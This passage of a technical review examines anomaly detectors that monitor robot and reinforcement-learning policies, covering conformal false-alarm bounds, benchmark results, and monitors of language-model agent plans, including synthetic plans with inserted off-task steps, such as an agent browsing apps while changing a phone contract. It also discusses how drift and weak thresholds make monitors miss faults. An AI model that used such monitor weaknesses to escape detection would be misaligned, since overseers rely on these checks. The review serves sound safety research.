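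Using five networks weakens the claim further. Prashant and colleagues acknowledge that a high guaranteed detection rate brings many false alarms, so they raise an alarm only when all five networks agree. But this rule also misses more anomalies. If each network alone flags 95% of anomalies, the five might agree on as few as 75%, because each could miss a different 5%. The published tests report AUROC, which does not depend on $\delta$, so they can't show whether the claim holds.

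The conformal proof requires the new score to be exchangeable with the calibration scores, but an anomaly comes from a different distribution. For any threshold set on normal data, there could be a fault whose scores always stay below it. For example, a robot that loses power and stands still produces almost no prediction error.

Recorded faults can bound the probability of missing a new fault, but only one of the same kind, so recordings of a jammed wheel don't help with a smudged lens. Suppose the operator has 50 trips with a jammed wheel and sets the threshold at the second smallest of their scores. By the same ranking argument, the probability of missing a new jammed wheel is $2/51$, or 3.9%, if that trip is exchangeable with the recorded ones. This threshold may be so low that normal trips often exceed it. If the scores of normal and faulty trips overlap too much, no choice of rank can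 satisfy the bounds on both false alarms and missed detections.

### What should happen after an alarm

A bound on false alarms limits how often they interrupt the robot's work. Whether the monitor also protects people depends on which faults it detects and what happens after an alarm.

After an alarm, the robot can stop, hand control to a simpler fallback controller, return to a familiar state or ask a person for help. Stopping is the easiest option and is safe for a delivery robot in most corridors, but a car that stops in the fast lane creates a new danger. Moving back towards a familiar state worked in the robot-arm trials with RC-NF, where the policy resumed once the score had returned to normal. A person can deal with situations that no engineer planned for, but needs time to understand what has happened. Huang and colleagues leave recovery to future work and suggest identifying the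 type of failure first, so that the response can fit it.

Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2024) argue in *Can you trust your Agent?* that a detector is useless without a fallback that can keep the system safe. They cite an architecture in which a monitor switches control between a learned controller and a safe fallback. Its designers claim that only the recovery system then needs certification. That would make certification much easier, but the approach relies on the monitor raising the alarm early enough for the fallback to work.

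### Do alarms make the system safer?

Cai and Koutsoukos ended each braking simulation at the first alarm, so their results do not show how many collisions a fallback would have prevented. In another test, they painted black lines on a simulated road to mislead a self-driving car. The detector raised an alarm in all 105 runs, but the attack caused a crash in only 69 of them.

Haider and colleagues measured the effect on safety more directly. They trained a simulated robot arm to pick up a box and move it to a target, which it did in 99 of 100 runs. They then changed the task in five ways and recorded 100 runs of each. A run was critical if the box fell to the floor, or onto the table from more than ten centimetres. For every critical run, they repeated the simulation, stopping the arm earlier each time, until the box no longer fell. An alarm counted as timely only if it came before the last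 moment when stopping would have prevented the fall.

Each of the three detectors tested had its threshold at the 99th percentile of the scores from normal runs. The table shows the results for PEDM, which had the highest average rate of timely alarms. PEDM compares each state with the prediction of a learned dynamics model. The last column gives the share of non-critical runs in which it raised an alarm.

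| Change | AUROC | Critical runs | Preventable by stopping | Timely alarms | Needless alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box twice as large | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 98% | 98% |
| Box 20 times as heavy | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 43% | 56% |
| Sphere instead of a box | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 81% | 98% |
| Box near the edge of the table | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 75% | 52% |
| Box that moves by itself | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 29% | 100% |

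The AUROC looks excellent for three of the changes, but it only measures how well the detector separates changed runs from unchanged ones, not whether the change was dangerous or the alarm came in time. For the moving box, the AUROC is 0.98, but the alarm came in time in only 29% of critical runs. Stopping the arm could prevent fewer than half of these accidents in any case, probably because the box can slide off the table on its own. The detector receives only positions and movements, so the heavy box's extra weight doesn't affect its input until the arm touches the box. To prevent the fall, however, the arm has to stop an average of 19 steps beforehand.

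Still, the percentages imply that PEDM raised a timely alarm in about 122 of the 198 critical runs, so stopping the arm at each alarm could have prevented roughly 60% of the accidents. It would also have caused about 227 needless stops in the 302 changed runs without an accident. This is a large safety gain if a stop causes little disruption, as it might for an arm in a fenced-off cell. The figures for needless alarms appear to cover only the changed runs, so they do not show how often PEDM would interrupt ordinary work.

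The choice of detector also mattered. A simple comparison with the nearest training states gave timely alarms in 92% of the critical runs with a box near the edge, more than PEDM did, but in only 10% of the critical runs with a heavy box. Haider and colleagues conclude that designers need to understand which unknown situations are likely before choosing a detector. They also conclude that out-of-distribution detection is very sensitive but not very specific.

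Their calculation also assumes that every alarm leads to a stop. If a person decides whether to stop, false alarms can reduce safety as well as productivity. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that false alarms may train operators to ignore alerts. An operator who has seen the arm stop for hundreds of harmless changes may well override an alarm for a real hazard.

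## Which benchmarks test these detectors, and what have they found?

Real faults are too rare and dangerous to collect in large numbers, so most benchmarks create artificial ones, usually in a simulator. A benchmark's designers choose which faults to include, how severe to make them, and which normal data to compare them with. Each choice can change the ranking of the detectors.

### The first simulator benchmarks

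In *Benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro (2021) proposed what they believed to be the first such benchmark for reinforcement learning. They changed the physics of two standard simulations, CartPole and Pendulum, for instance by varying gravity in CartPole from a tenth to ten times its normal strength. In the video game Pong, they corrupted the images with noise or blur. They tested detectors only on versions in which the trained policy failed, so they excluded, for example, a longer pole that the policy could still balance.

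All three detectors in the study measured how uncertain the agent's networks were. The results list each detector's highest AUROC scores, from the test versions that suited it best, so an operator who doesn't know which fault will occur can't count on matching them. An ensemble of networks reached 0.993 in CartPole when the pole was four times as long as usual, but 0.833 when gravity was ten times as strong. Its best result in Pendulum was 0.619, the lowest of the three detectors.

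*Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection* (Danesh and Fern, 2021) focuses on changes in how a system evolves over time. Its detector predicts upcoming states from earlier ones with a recurrent network and uses the prediction error as its score. *DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) lists the eight faults used in Danesh and Fern's benchmark. Four affect the sensors (noise, a shutdown, miscalibration and drift) and four affect the dynamics (wind from the left, wind from the right, altered gravity and an altered body).

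In 2023, Haider and colleagues introduced PEDM, a detector based on a learned dynamics model, and tested it with noisy, scaled or offset actions, changed body masses and outside forces, each in a minor and a severe version. Nasvytis and colleagues then added tests with noise that carries over from one step to the next, like the error from a smudged lens. Their detector, DEXTER, calculates 794 statistics for each signal over a short window and passes them to an isolation forest, which splits the data at random and gives high scores to windows that take only a few splits to separate from the rest.

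Aljaafari and colleagues reduced the 794 statistics to two, the average over the window and a measure of how closely the latest value resembles the others. Their detector, also called DEEDEE, trains in about two seconds, compared with four minutes for PEDM and 20 minutes for DEXTER. The table averages the AUROC values they report for each group of tests.

| Test | PEDM | DEXTER | DEEDEE |
|---|---|---|---|
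| Correlated noise in the readings | 0.62 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| Correlated noise in the state itself | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.79 |
| Changed actions, masses and forces | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

On the last group, the three detectors have similar average scores but differ widely on individual faults. In Reacher, the simulated two-joint arm, PEDM scored at least 0.95 under severe changes to the actions or severe outside forces, while DEEDEE scored between 0.65 and 0.72.

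Some results hardly depend on how severe the fault is. In Pusher, a simulated arm that pushes an object, PEDM had an AUROC of 0.80 for both minor and severe action noise, and the same value for both levels of action offset and outside force. A detector that reacts to a fault should usually detect the severe version more easily. The choice of normal data may explain this, because Aljaafari and colleagues labelled the steps before a fault as normal and the steps after it as anomalous. With these labels, a score that rises during every episode, with or without a fault, will seem to detect every fault about equally well.

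### Comparing scores from the same time steps

In an extreme case of this problem, a "detector" ignores the delivery robot and outputs the number of seconds since the trip began. Every score after a fault starts is higher than every score before it, so the AUROC is 1.

Mittag and colleagues prevent this in OOD-RL-Bench with *matched-time* evaluation. For every faulty run, they record a run with the same random seed but no fault. They then compare the scores after the fault begins with the scores from the same time steps of the normal run. The clock gives identical scores in both, so its AUROC falls to 0.5.

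The effect on a real detector can be almost as large. One of the eight detectors in the benchmark estimates *Lyapunov divergence*, the rate at which a trajectory moves away from the most similar normal one. Its average AUROC was 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared later steps with earlier ones, but only 0.539 with the matched-time control. When they labelled the later part of normal runs as anomalous to measure the bias directly, the detector still had an AUROC of 0.812. The control lowered PEDM's AUROC much less, from 0.935 to 0.874.

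The bias from comparing later steps with earlier ones can also make a detector look worse than it is. This would happen to the benchmark's kernel density detector, which gives a high score to states with few normal examples nearby. Its score tends to fall during an episode, so its AUROC on the mislabelled normal runs was 0.376.

If a fault acts on a live run, the faulty and normal runs diverge, and a detector can reach a high AUROC by detecting the fault's consequences. That seems reasonable, because an operator cares about those consequences too. However, matched-time evaluation works only in testing, because an operator has no fault-free copy of today's trip to compare against. The operator's alarm threshold has to account for elapsed time instead.

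### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

Mittag and colleagues demonstrated OOD-RL-Bench with a single trained policy for LunarLander, whose state is eight numbers, including the spacecraft's position, speed and tilt. They fitted every detector to 30 normal runs and tested it on 20 runs for each of nine faults. A run lasts up to 500 steps, and the fault begins at step 166. The table gives averages over the nine faults. The false-positive rate is measured at the threshold that catches 95% of the anomalous steps, and the delay is measured at each detector's own alarm threshold.

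| Detector | What raises the score | AUROC | False-positive rate | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEDM | The next state differs from the predictions | 0.874 | 0.378 | 272 |
| Time-series features | Statistics over a window are unusual | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49 |
| Kernel density | Few normal examples lie nearby | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Several predictive models disagree | 0.720 | 0.642 | 132 |
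| Autoencoder | The network reconstructs the input badly | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130 |
| Mahalanobis distance | The input lies far from the normal average, relative to the usual spread | 0.649 | 0.743 | 109 |
| Lyapunov divergence | The trajectory moves away from similar normal ones | 0.539 | 0.742 | 262 |
| CUSUM | Small deviations add up | 0.495 | 0.806 | 146 |

The suite contains no VAE or normalizing flow, so this ranking doesn't directly show how well either would do. The most similar detectors tested are the ordinary autoencoder and kernel density, and both are well behind the top two. A VAE that scores single states by reconstruction error might do about as well as the autoencoder. A conditional VAE such as COTD, which scores transitions, has more in common with PEDM. Adding either would be easy, because a new detector needs only one function that fits it to normal runs and another that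 scores a run.

The small gaps between kernel density, ensemble disagreement and the autoencoder are weak evidence that one is better than another, because the test used one policy and 20 runs per fault. The differences between faults are much larger. The next table shows the best detector for each fault and its average delay.

| Fault | Best detector | AUROC | Delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in the readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
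| Readings shuffled over time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0 |
| Readings that drop to zero at random | Time-series features | 0.998 | 1 |
| Readings that jump to a new range | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0 |
| Every movement scaled up | PEDM | 0.927 | 297 |
| An engine command that sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45 |
| Scaling that builds up gradually | PEDM | 0.869 | 326 |
| Delayed readings | PEDM | 0.697 | 323 |
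| Movements scaled up only when the main engine fires | PEDM | 0.636 | 334 |

The four easiest faults all corrupt recorded readings in ways that a much simpler check might also detect. Kernel density does well on the sticking engine command because the lander soon ends up in places it normally never visits, but it can't identify the engine as the cause.

The fault in the last row may be easier to detect than its AUROC suggests. It alters the movement only on steps when the policy fires the main engine, but the benchmark labels every step after the onset as anomalous. If the engine fired on 30% of steps, a detector that recognized every altered step and scored the others like normal steps would have an AUROC of only $0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65$. PEDM's 0.636 is close to that. Mittag and colleagues do not report how often the engine fires, so PEDM could be anywhere from poor to nearly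 perfect on the altered steps.

A fault's severity affects detection as much as its kind does. PEDM had an AUROC of 0.927 when Mittag and colleagues multiplied every movement by 2.2, but only 0.608 when they multiplied by 1.15. To tell whether PEDM can detect a worn bearing, a designer would therefore need to know how much the wear changes the movements.

### A good ranking can come with a late alarm

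When the scaling built up gradually, PEDM ranked faulty steps above normal ones with an AUROC of 0.869, but it raised its first alarm after an average of 326 steps. The fault reached full strength after 200 steps, and the run ended after 334. Most faulty steps scored higher than usual but stayed below PEDM's threshold, which is the maximum score on held-out normal data. The time-series features had a lower AUROC, 0.799, but raised an alarm after 81 steps.

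The detectors did not have the same false-alarm rate, so these delays don't show that the time-series features are the better monitor. Most detectors used a high percentile of the normal scores as the threshold, which normal steps exceed more often than the maximum that PEDM used. A detector that flagged 2% of all steps at random would have an average delay of about 49 steps, the same as the time-series features. With delayed readings, the time-series features had an AUROC of 0.533, barely better than chance, but their first alarm came after 73 steps on average. Many of those alarms were probably false alarms that happened to occur after the onset. To compare delays fairly, researchers would have to set all thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate per run.

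### More environments and policies

*Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, by the same three researchers, uses a larger version of the benchmark. This version covers six environments, including LunarLander, a simulated humanoid and the game Breakout, with ten separately trained policies in each. The researchers tested fifteen detectors on the four kinds of fault that were suitable in every environment. They chose the severity levels without looking at any detector's results, so they could not accidentally favour one.

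Their new detector, ACTI, had the highest average AUROC, 0.958. It uses one network to predict the next state from the current state and action, and another to predict the step backwards. The score depends on how the two likelihoods differ. The researchers also tested a version without the backward network, ACTI-Forward, which starts from the negative log density of the next state,

$$\ell_t = -\log q(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t),$$

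where $q$ is a normal distribution around the network's prediction. It then compares this value with the mean $\mu(t)$ and standard deviation $\sigma(t)$ at the same time step of normal runs:

$$z_t = \frac{|\ell_t - \mu(t)|}{\sigma(t)}.$$

The final score is the average of the last 20 values of $z_t$. Because of the absolute value, steps that are unusually *easy* to predict also raise the score, as in a typicality test.

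ACTI-Forward raised alarms sooner than ACTI, and its AUROC was not significantly different, so the researchers recommend the simpler version. New detectors need close comparisons like this one. Without it, readers would probably have credited ACTI's success to the backward network.

At medium severity, two other parts of ACTI also raised the AUROC: averaging over 20 steps instead of using a single step added 0.040, and correcting for the time step added 0.009. Including the action added 0.010 across all severity levels, though it had seemed to add 0.09 in a pilot with one policy and no matched-time control. Eight of the fifteen detectors appeared to detect something on normal runs that were treated as if a fault had occurred.

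Smoothing thus contributed about four times as much as knowing the action, so a benchmark that compares a smoothed detector with an unsmoothed one may mostly measure the effect of smoothing. ACTI-Forward also uses a much simpler density model than a flow, so a detector may not need a flexible density model to do well on faults of this kind.

### Three faults on a simulated robot arm

Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-Anomaly-10 from ten simulated tasks, such as putting a mug in a microwave and closing the door. In one type of fault, the gripper stays open when it should grasp an object. In another, it loses all friction and the object slips. In a third, which occurs in only one task, the arm carries a book towards the wrong compartment of a desk organizer.

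The RC-NF paper compared its method, a flow conditioned on the robot and its task, with FAIL-Detect and three vision-language models. The vision-language models received one image per second and a description of the task, and had to rate the latest image from 0 (normal) to 10. The table shows the AUROC for each method.

| Detector | Gripper stays open | Object slips | Wrong compartment | Published average |
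|---|---|---|---|---|
| RC-NF | 0.931 | 0.920 | 0.968 | 0.931 |
| GPT-5 | 0.914 | 0.894 | 0.490 | 0.850 |
| Claude 4.5 | 0.875 | 0.855 | 0.529 | 0.821 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| FAIL-Detect | 0.788 | 0.667 | 0.656 | 0.718 |

On the two gripper faults, GPT-5 scored within 0.03 of RC-NF, although it worked from a prompt alone and RC-NF had trained on 50 demonstrations of each task. On the wrong-compartment fault, the language models did no better than chance. The published averages give this fault little weight, apparently because it has only three variants while the others occur in all ten tasks. If all three faults counted equally, RC-NF's lead over GPT-5 would grow from 0.08 to 0.17. The three language models date from 2025, and newer ones may be better at judging where an arm is heading. RC-NF would still be faster, taking less than a tenth of a second per check.

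FAIL-Detect does not receive the task description, which puts it at a disadvantage when the book goes into the wrong compartment. Its AUROC fell to 0.5 when Zhou and colleagues added training demonstrations in which the other compartments were correct. The training data then included the same movement, and FAIL-Detect had no input indicating that it belonged to a different task.

A flow's input features can matter more than the flow itself. RC-NF normally tracks how the objects' outlines move relative to each other. Without this part of the network, its AUROC for the wrong compartment fell from 0.968 to 0.102, so it usually ranked the wrong movement as more normal than the correct steps before it.

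Like the early simulator benchmarks, this one labels everything before the fault as normal and everything after it as anomalous, without a matched-time control. Zhou and colleagues rebalanced the training data to keep RC-NF's score steady over a demonstration, which should limit the resulting bias for their own detector, but the effect on the other detectors is unclear. The comparison also lacks a simple baseline. A rule that checks whether the object moves with the gripper might detect the first two faults without a generative model.

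### Plans written by language-model agents

A language-model agent carries out a task by writing steps and calling software tools, so its trajectory consists of text instead of positions and speeds. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested detectors on plans from two public collections, one of which covers business tasks in areas such as banking and telecommunications. The anomalies were valid plans into which GPT-5 had inserted one to three unsuitable steps. For example, an agent that should change a customer's phone contract also searches for new apps to download.

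Advani compared three kinds of detector: standard methods such as a VAE, a new sequence model called Trajectory Guard, and general-purpose language models used to judge whether a plan is anomalous. The table gives *precision*, the share of alarms that are correct, and *recall*, the share of anomalies detected. F1 is their harmonic mean.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Flash 1.5 as judge | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.95 |
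| Trajectory Guard | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o mini as judge | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| DeepSeek v3.2-exp as judge | 0.77 | 0.94 | 0.85 |
| Phi-3-mini as judge | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| VAE | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| One-class SVM | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.55 |
| Isolation forest | 0.43 | 0.70 | 0.53 |

About 46% of the test plans were anomalous, so a detector that flagged every plan would have an F1 of about 0.63. The one-class SVM, which draws a boundary around the normal data, and the isolation forest both scored lower. The VAE did only a little better, although most of its alarms were correct.

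The VAE was at a serious disadvantage, however, because Advani gave it only the average of the vectors representing each step. Averaging removes the order of the steps, and one odd step among ten barely changes the result. Trajectory Guard instead reads the steps in order with a recurrent autoencoder. It also learns to place each plan close to its task in latent space, so that a sensible plan for the wrong task stands out. On separate validation data, its F1 was 0.75 with the reconstruction part alone, 0.82 with the task-matching part alone and 0.92 with both. The VAE's low score is therefore weak evidence against VAEs in general. A recurrent VAE that takes the task as an input would be a fairer comparison, but Advani did not include one.

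Trajectory Guard takes 32 milliseconds to check a plan on a graphics card, while the judges take 557 to 892 milliseconds. The difference matters if a monitor has to check thousands of plans. When a single agent is about to delete a customer's files, waiting less than a second for a slightly more accurate judge seems acceptable.

The anomalies may also be easier to detect than real ones. Inserting steps makes a plan longer, so length alone is some evidence of an anomaly. Advani acknowledges that using anomalies from GPT-5 risks making the test circular, and therefore added recorded failures from two outside collections, RAS-Eval and Who&When. Trajectory Guard detected 86% of the failures from RAS-Eval and 92% of those from Who&When. But these tests contained no normal plans, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. Plans from an unfamiliar source may also look anomalous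 just because of their format.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) aims to detect anomalous trajectories and also locate the faulty step, so the agent can go back to it instead of starting again. Its dataset, TrajBench, has 63,484 trajectories from 13 kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and web navigation. Half are normal. To make each of the others, the researchers altered one step of a normal trajectory and had a language model write the rest. The anomalies include errors that make the task fail, pointless detours, and agents that carry on when the task is impossible or already complete.

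Liu and colleagues built the detector, TrajAD, by fine-tuning a language model with four billion parameters on labelled examples of both halves. It reached an F1 of 81.8%, compared with 70.4% for the same model without fine-tuning. The difference was much larger in locating errors. TrajAD identified the right step and described the error acceptably in 53.8% of cases, while none of the four untuned models exceeded 10%. The untuned models had at most eight billion parameters, so the results do not show how a leading language model would compare.

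Liu and colleagues tested TrajAD on unfamiliar tasks by excluding all tasks in simulated physical environments from its training. Its F1 on those tasks was 83.1%, compared with 83.8% for a version trained on them. Its success at locating errors fell more, from 52.5% to 38.3%. The detection result is encouraging, but the same process generated the anomalies in every domain, so TrajAD may partly recognize the writing of the language model that completed the altered trajectories. The normal trajectories have no such continuation.

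TrajAD is a supervised detector trained on examples of faults, and its tests include no VAE or other model trained only on normal data. The comparison in *Trajectory Guard* is therefore more relevant to scores from generative models, even though its VAE received poor input.

### Generative scores against simpler ones

Direct comparisons between deep generative models and simpler detectors have mixed results. In the highway tests by Chakraborty and colleagues, a constant-velocity formula came within 0.04 of the full model. In the BotFails tests, the mean and standard deviation of pretrained image features worked better than a flow's noise score. In COTD's results, shown in the table in the section on variational autoencoders, the conditional VAEs have a higher AUROC than DEXTER for changed physical parameters, but usually a lower one for disturbed actions.

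None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the generative model, because the detectors also differ in their inputs and in how many steps they combine. The results for ACTI and RC-NF suggest that these differences can easily matter more than the choice of model. A proper test would give a VAE, a flow and a simple Gaussian model the same inputs and smoothing, then compare their matched-time scores at equal false-alarm rates.

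Most researchers in this field test their own detectors, and the new detector usually comes first. This can happen without dishonesty, because researchers tend to choose tests that target the same weakness in earlier methods that their detector was designed to address. PEDM's ranking has varied between studies. It had an average AUROC of only 0.57 to 0.62 on correlated noise when Aljaafari and colleagues compared it with DEEDEE. It ranked first in the first OOD-RL-Bench study, which introduced no new detector, but lost to ACTI in the follow-up by the same researchers. An average AUROC from one paper is therefore a poor basis for choosing a detector unless the operator expects faults similar to those tested.

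The simulator benchmarks also don't account for whether a fault does harm, so a lander that copes with a sticking engine command counts the same as one that crashes. Deep-Flow's rule-based labels come closer to measuring safety, but a benchmark for safety monitors would need to record which runs break a stated limit and when.

Before adopting a generative model, an operator with a log of normal trips can compare it with a simpler detector based on window statistics, which takes seconds to train. Engineers can test both by injecting a few plausible faults, such as delayed readings or a slipping wheel, into recorded or simulated trips. If a flow does not clearly beat the window statistics on those faults, the simpler detector is probably the better choice because it is easier to inspect and recalibrate.

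## What happens to the detector when the policy or the environment changes?

The simulator benchmarks in the previous section keep the policy fixed and introduce a fault partway through a run. Over a year of service, a delivery robot also goes through ordinary changes. Its manufacturer updates its software, its wheels wear down, its owner moves it to another floor, and the people in the building get used to it. Each of these changes can raise the anomaly score, but the operator does not want an alarm for all of them.

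### Four kinds of change

The density of a trajectory has three factors: the distribution of starting states $\mu$, the policy $\pi$ and the transition dynamics $T$. The table shows which factors each change affects.

| Change | What moves | Does the operator want an alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy | $\pi$, and with it how often the robot visits each state | Not for a successful update, but yes if the update makes the robot unsafe |
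| Wear in the machine | $T$, because the same command has a slightly different effect | Yes, once the machine needs maintenance |
| New environment or task | $\mu$ and usually $T$; a new task also changes which actions the policy chooses | Yes, until someone has checked that the robot copes |
| Other agents that adapt | $T$, because people are part of the robot's environment | Only if their new behaviour creates a hazard |

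A score does not provide enough information to fill in the last column, because it may rise by the same amount whether an update makes the robot stay further from people or closer to them.

Wear is also much slower than the faults in most tests. The gradual fault in OOD-RL-Bench reached full strength within 200 steps, whereas a wheel may take months to wear down. Consecutive trips will look almost the same, even if the first and last trips of the year differ clearly.

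### A policy update in an unchanged building

Suppose the corridor forks, and the robot's policy turns left on 95% of its visits and right on the other 5%. Each turn leads to its own next state. A model that predicts the next state from the current state alone learns an average over the policy's actions:

$$p_{\text{old}}(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)\, T(s' \mid s, a).$$

At the fork, the model gives the left corridor a probability of 0.95 and the right corridor 0.05. The scores are $-\ln 0.95 = 0.05$ and $-\ln 0.05 = 3.00$ nats, and their mean over many visits is 0.20.

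Engineers then retrain the policy to avoid the busy left corridor, so the robot turns left on only 10% of its visits. The mean score under the old model becomes $0.10 \times 0.05 + 0.90 \times 3.00 = 2.70$ nats, although the floor, motors and corridors have not changed. If the alarm threshold lies between the two scores, the monitor raises an alarm on 90% of visits to the fork instead of 5%. Little of the rise comes from the new policy being harder to predict, since a model trained on its trips would have a mean score of 0.33 nats. The remaining 2.4 nats (approximately) of the 2.70 are the KL divergence between the new and old distributions.

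A model that also takes the action as an input avoids this problem. It learns that a left turn leads to the left corridor and a right turn to the right one, so both turns score close to zero before and after the update. The training data must cover both actions. A log with 1,000 visits to the fork contains about 50 right turns, which may be enough. If the old policy had never turned right, the model would have to extrapolate, and its score for a right turn could be high or low. The same applies to states that only the new policy reaches, such as the right corridor at full speed.

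However, such a model misses errors in the policy, such as a bad update that steers the robot towards people. A second score for actions, $-\log \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid s)$, would detect the unusual steering, but it would also rise after every harmless update. Computing the two scores separately can help engineers find the cause. If only the action score rises, the policy has probably changed, while a higher transition score suggests a change in the machine or its surroundings.

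COTD, the detector made of five conditional VAEs, conditions only on the previous state. Prashant and colleagues define the policy as a function that returns one action per state, so an update can replace a left turn with a right turn, and the new transition may be absent from the training data. The 2.70 nats does not apply to COTD, because its score is a reconstruction error and its encoder also receives the next state. The networks might reconstruct the unfamiliar transition accurately.

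Tests in the COTD paper with randomly disturbed actions suggest that COTD would often react to a policy update, though none of them used a retrained policy. COTD receives only states, so it cannot distinguish a disturbed action from a new policy choice that moves the robot in the same way. How strongly it reacts to a real update would depend on how much the actions change.

Prashant and colleagues describe the architecture as independent of the RL algorithm and consider it an advantage that engineers can modify the system's learned components separately. The training procedure works with any finished policy, but a trained COTD detector is specific to one policy. If that policy is updated, engineers would probably have to retrain the networks and collect new calibration errors.

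Other detectors are specific to one policy by definition. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) defines anomalies as deviations from the nominal execution of the trained policy. Its detector collects camera images while that policy runs under normal conditions, and flags a new image if it lies too far from all of them in a feature space. If an updated policy approaches a door handle from the other side, the detector may flag the images from the robot's wrist camera even when the robot opens the door successfully.

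### Moving a detector from one policy to another

Several papers from 2026 test a detector on a policy other than the one that produced its training data. Their detectors are classifiers trained on both successful and failed runs, so the results are only indirect evidence about density models. The policies are also separate designs rather than successive versions of one policy, so the change is probably larger than a typical update.

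*ReAP* (Liu, Qing et al., 2026) combines a classifier for the current camera image with a network that predicts how the planned actions will change the image features. *Foresight* (Zhang, Lu et al., 2026) also predicts the effect of planned actions, and passes the sequence of predictions to a classifier. The last column of the table gives the result when the training data came from the tested policy itself. OpenVLA, π0, π0.5, SmolVLA and ACT are all policies for robot arms.

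| Detector and measure | Trained on | Tested on | Result | Result without a change of policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAP, balanced accuracy | OpenVLA | π0 | 0.818 | 0.865 |
| | π0 | OpenVLA | 0.676 | 0.770 |
| Foresight, AUROC | π0.5 | ACT | 0.94 | 0.93 |
| | SmolVLA | ACT | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| | π0.5 | SmolVLA | 0.67 | 0.79 |
| | ACT | π0.5 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

Foresight loses no performance when it is trained on π0.5's runs and tested on ACT's, but it falls almost to chance in the opposite direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because π0.5 shows a wider range of behaviour, including recoveries. In their example, a robot must pick up a toy lion and then a banana. ACT may fail after missing the lion, whereas π0.5 may pick up the banana and then return for the lion. A detector trained only on ACT's runs has no examples of such recoveries and may classify them as failures. If that explanation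 is right, an update that makes a policy better at recovering could increase false alarms.

ReAP's results include the effect of an old threshold, because it was trained and calibrated on one policy and tested unchanged on the other. Foresight's AUROC figures measure only whether the scores still separate failures from successes. When Foresight was moved from a variant of π0 to OpenVLA in simulation, its AUROC was 0.64 but its balanced accuracy was 0.90. No constant threshold on the same scores could achieve this, since a balanced accuracy of 0.90 would require an AUROC of at least 0.8. The time-varying threshold must therefore have contributed much of the accuracy, perhaps because scores rose at different times in failed and successful runs.

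*OGAM* (2026) monitors whether a policy attends to the right object. With the same nominal false-alarm setting of 5% for four policies, it detected 87% to 100% of failures and stopped 3% to 5% of successful runs. These results are encouraging, but the same setting can correspond to different thresholds, and *OGAM* cautions that these rates do not establish a bound.

In *ActProbe*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the test that comes closest to a real policy update. Their detector uses only the size of the policy's planned actions and how much successive plans differ where they overlap. They left the detector unchanged while fine-tuning the GR00T policy with reinforcement learning on one simulated task, and ended runs early when the detector predicted failure. The policy reached the usual success rate with 2.9 times fewer interactions. The alarms must have been useful on the whole, but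 training speed does not show whether their accuracy fell as the policy changed.

### How drift breaks the false-alarm bound

The conformal threshold bounds false alarms because a new normal trip is equally likely to take any rank among the calibration trips. Drift removes this property. If worn wheels raise the scores a little every week, the newest trip will tend to rank near the top, even though the robot still works well. The trips are then no longer exchangeable, so the proof of the bound no longer applies.

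The effect of a policy or environment change on the detector depends on how far the scores move. Suppose each trip has one score, the scores of normal trips follow a Gaussian distribution, and the threshold is the 95th percentile of that distribution.

| Shift in the scores of normal trips | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation down | 0.4% |
| None | 5% |
| Half a standard deviation up | 13% |
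| One standard deviation up | 26% |
| Two standard deviations up | 64% |

The drift in the first row may also lower the scores of faulty trips, in which case the monitor will miss more of them, even though the row looks like an improvement.

A weaker bound still holds: the false-alarm rate is at most $\alpha + d$, where $d$ is the *total variation distance* between the old and new distributions of normal trips. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any event. At the fork in the corridor, the probability of a right turn rose from 0.05 to 0.90. If the fork were the only decision on a trip, $d$ would be 0.85, and a 5% false-alarm rate could rise to at most 90%, the rate in the example.

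This bound soon becomes useless as trips get longer. Suppose the score at every step moves up by a tenth of its standard deviation. For a single step, $d$ is only 0.04, but for 500 independent steps it is 0.74. The effect on the actual false-alarm rate depends on how the monitor combines the steps. If the rate was 5% before the change, it rises to about 7% when the monitor uses the trip's highest score and to about 72% when it uses the average. Averaging therefore makes a monitor better at detecting weak, lasting faults, but also much more sensitive to harmless changes that are weak and lasting.

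### Old thresholds in new settings

Some of FAIL-Detect's experiments compare thresholds calibrated in the original setting with thresholds calibrated in each new one. In simulation, Xu and colleagues used only thresholds from the original setting, calibrated on successful runs with the camera in its usual place. They report that these thresholds worked well in test runs both with and without a camera shift. The shift lowered the policy's success rate from 85% to 63% when two arms had to pass a hammer, and from 77% to 53% when it had to assemble a frame.

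Xu and colleagues tested both kinds of threshold on the real robots. With the old thresholds, most scores became less accurate when a run began in an unfamiliar situation, such as a crumpled towel. At times, the detector flagged most runs, including nearly all the successful ones. They attribute this to the quality of the successful runs, which were often slow or jerky and had higher scores than successes in the original setting. They suggest that some of these runs should perhaps count as failures. An operator who cares only whether the towel ends up folded would call the alarms false, but one who worries about jerky movements near people might want them.

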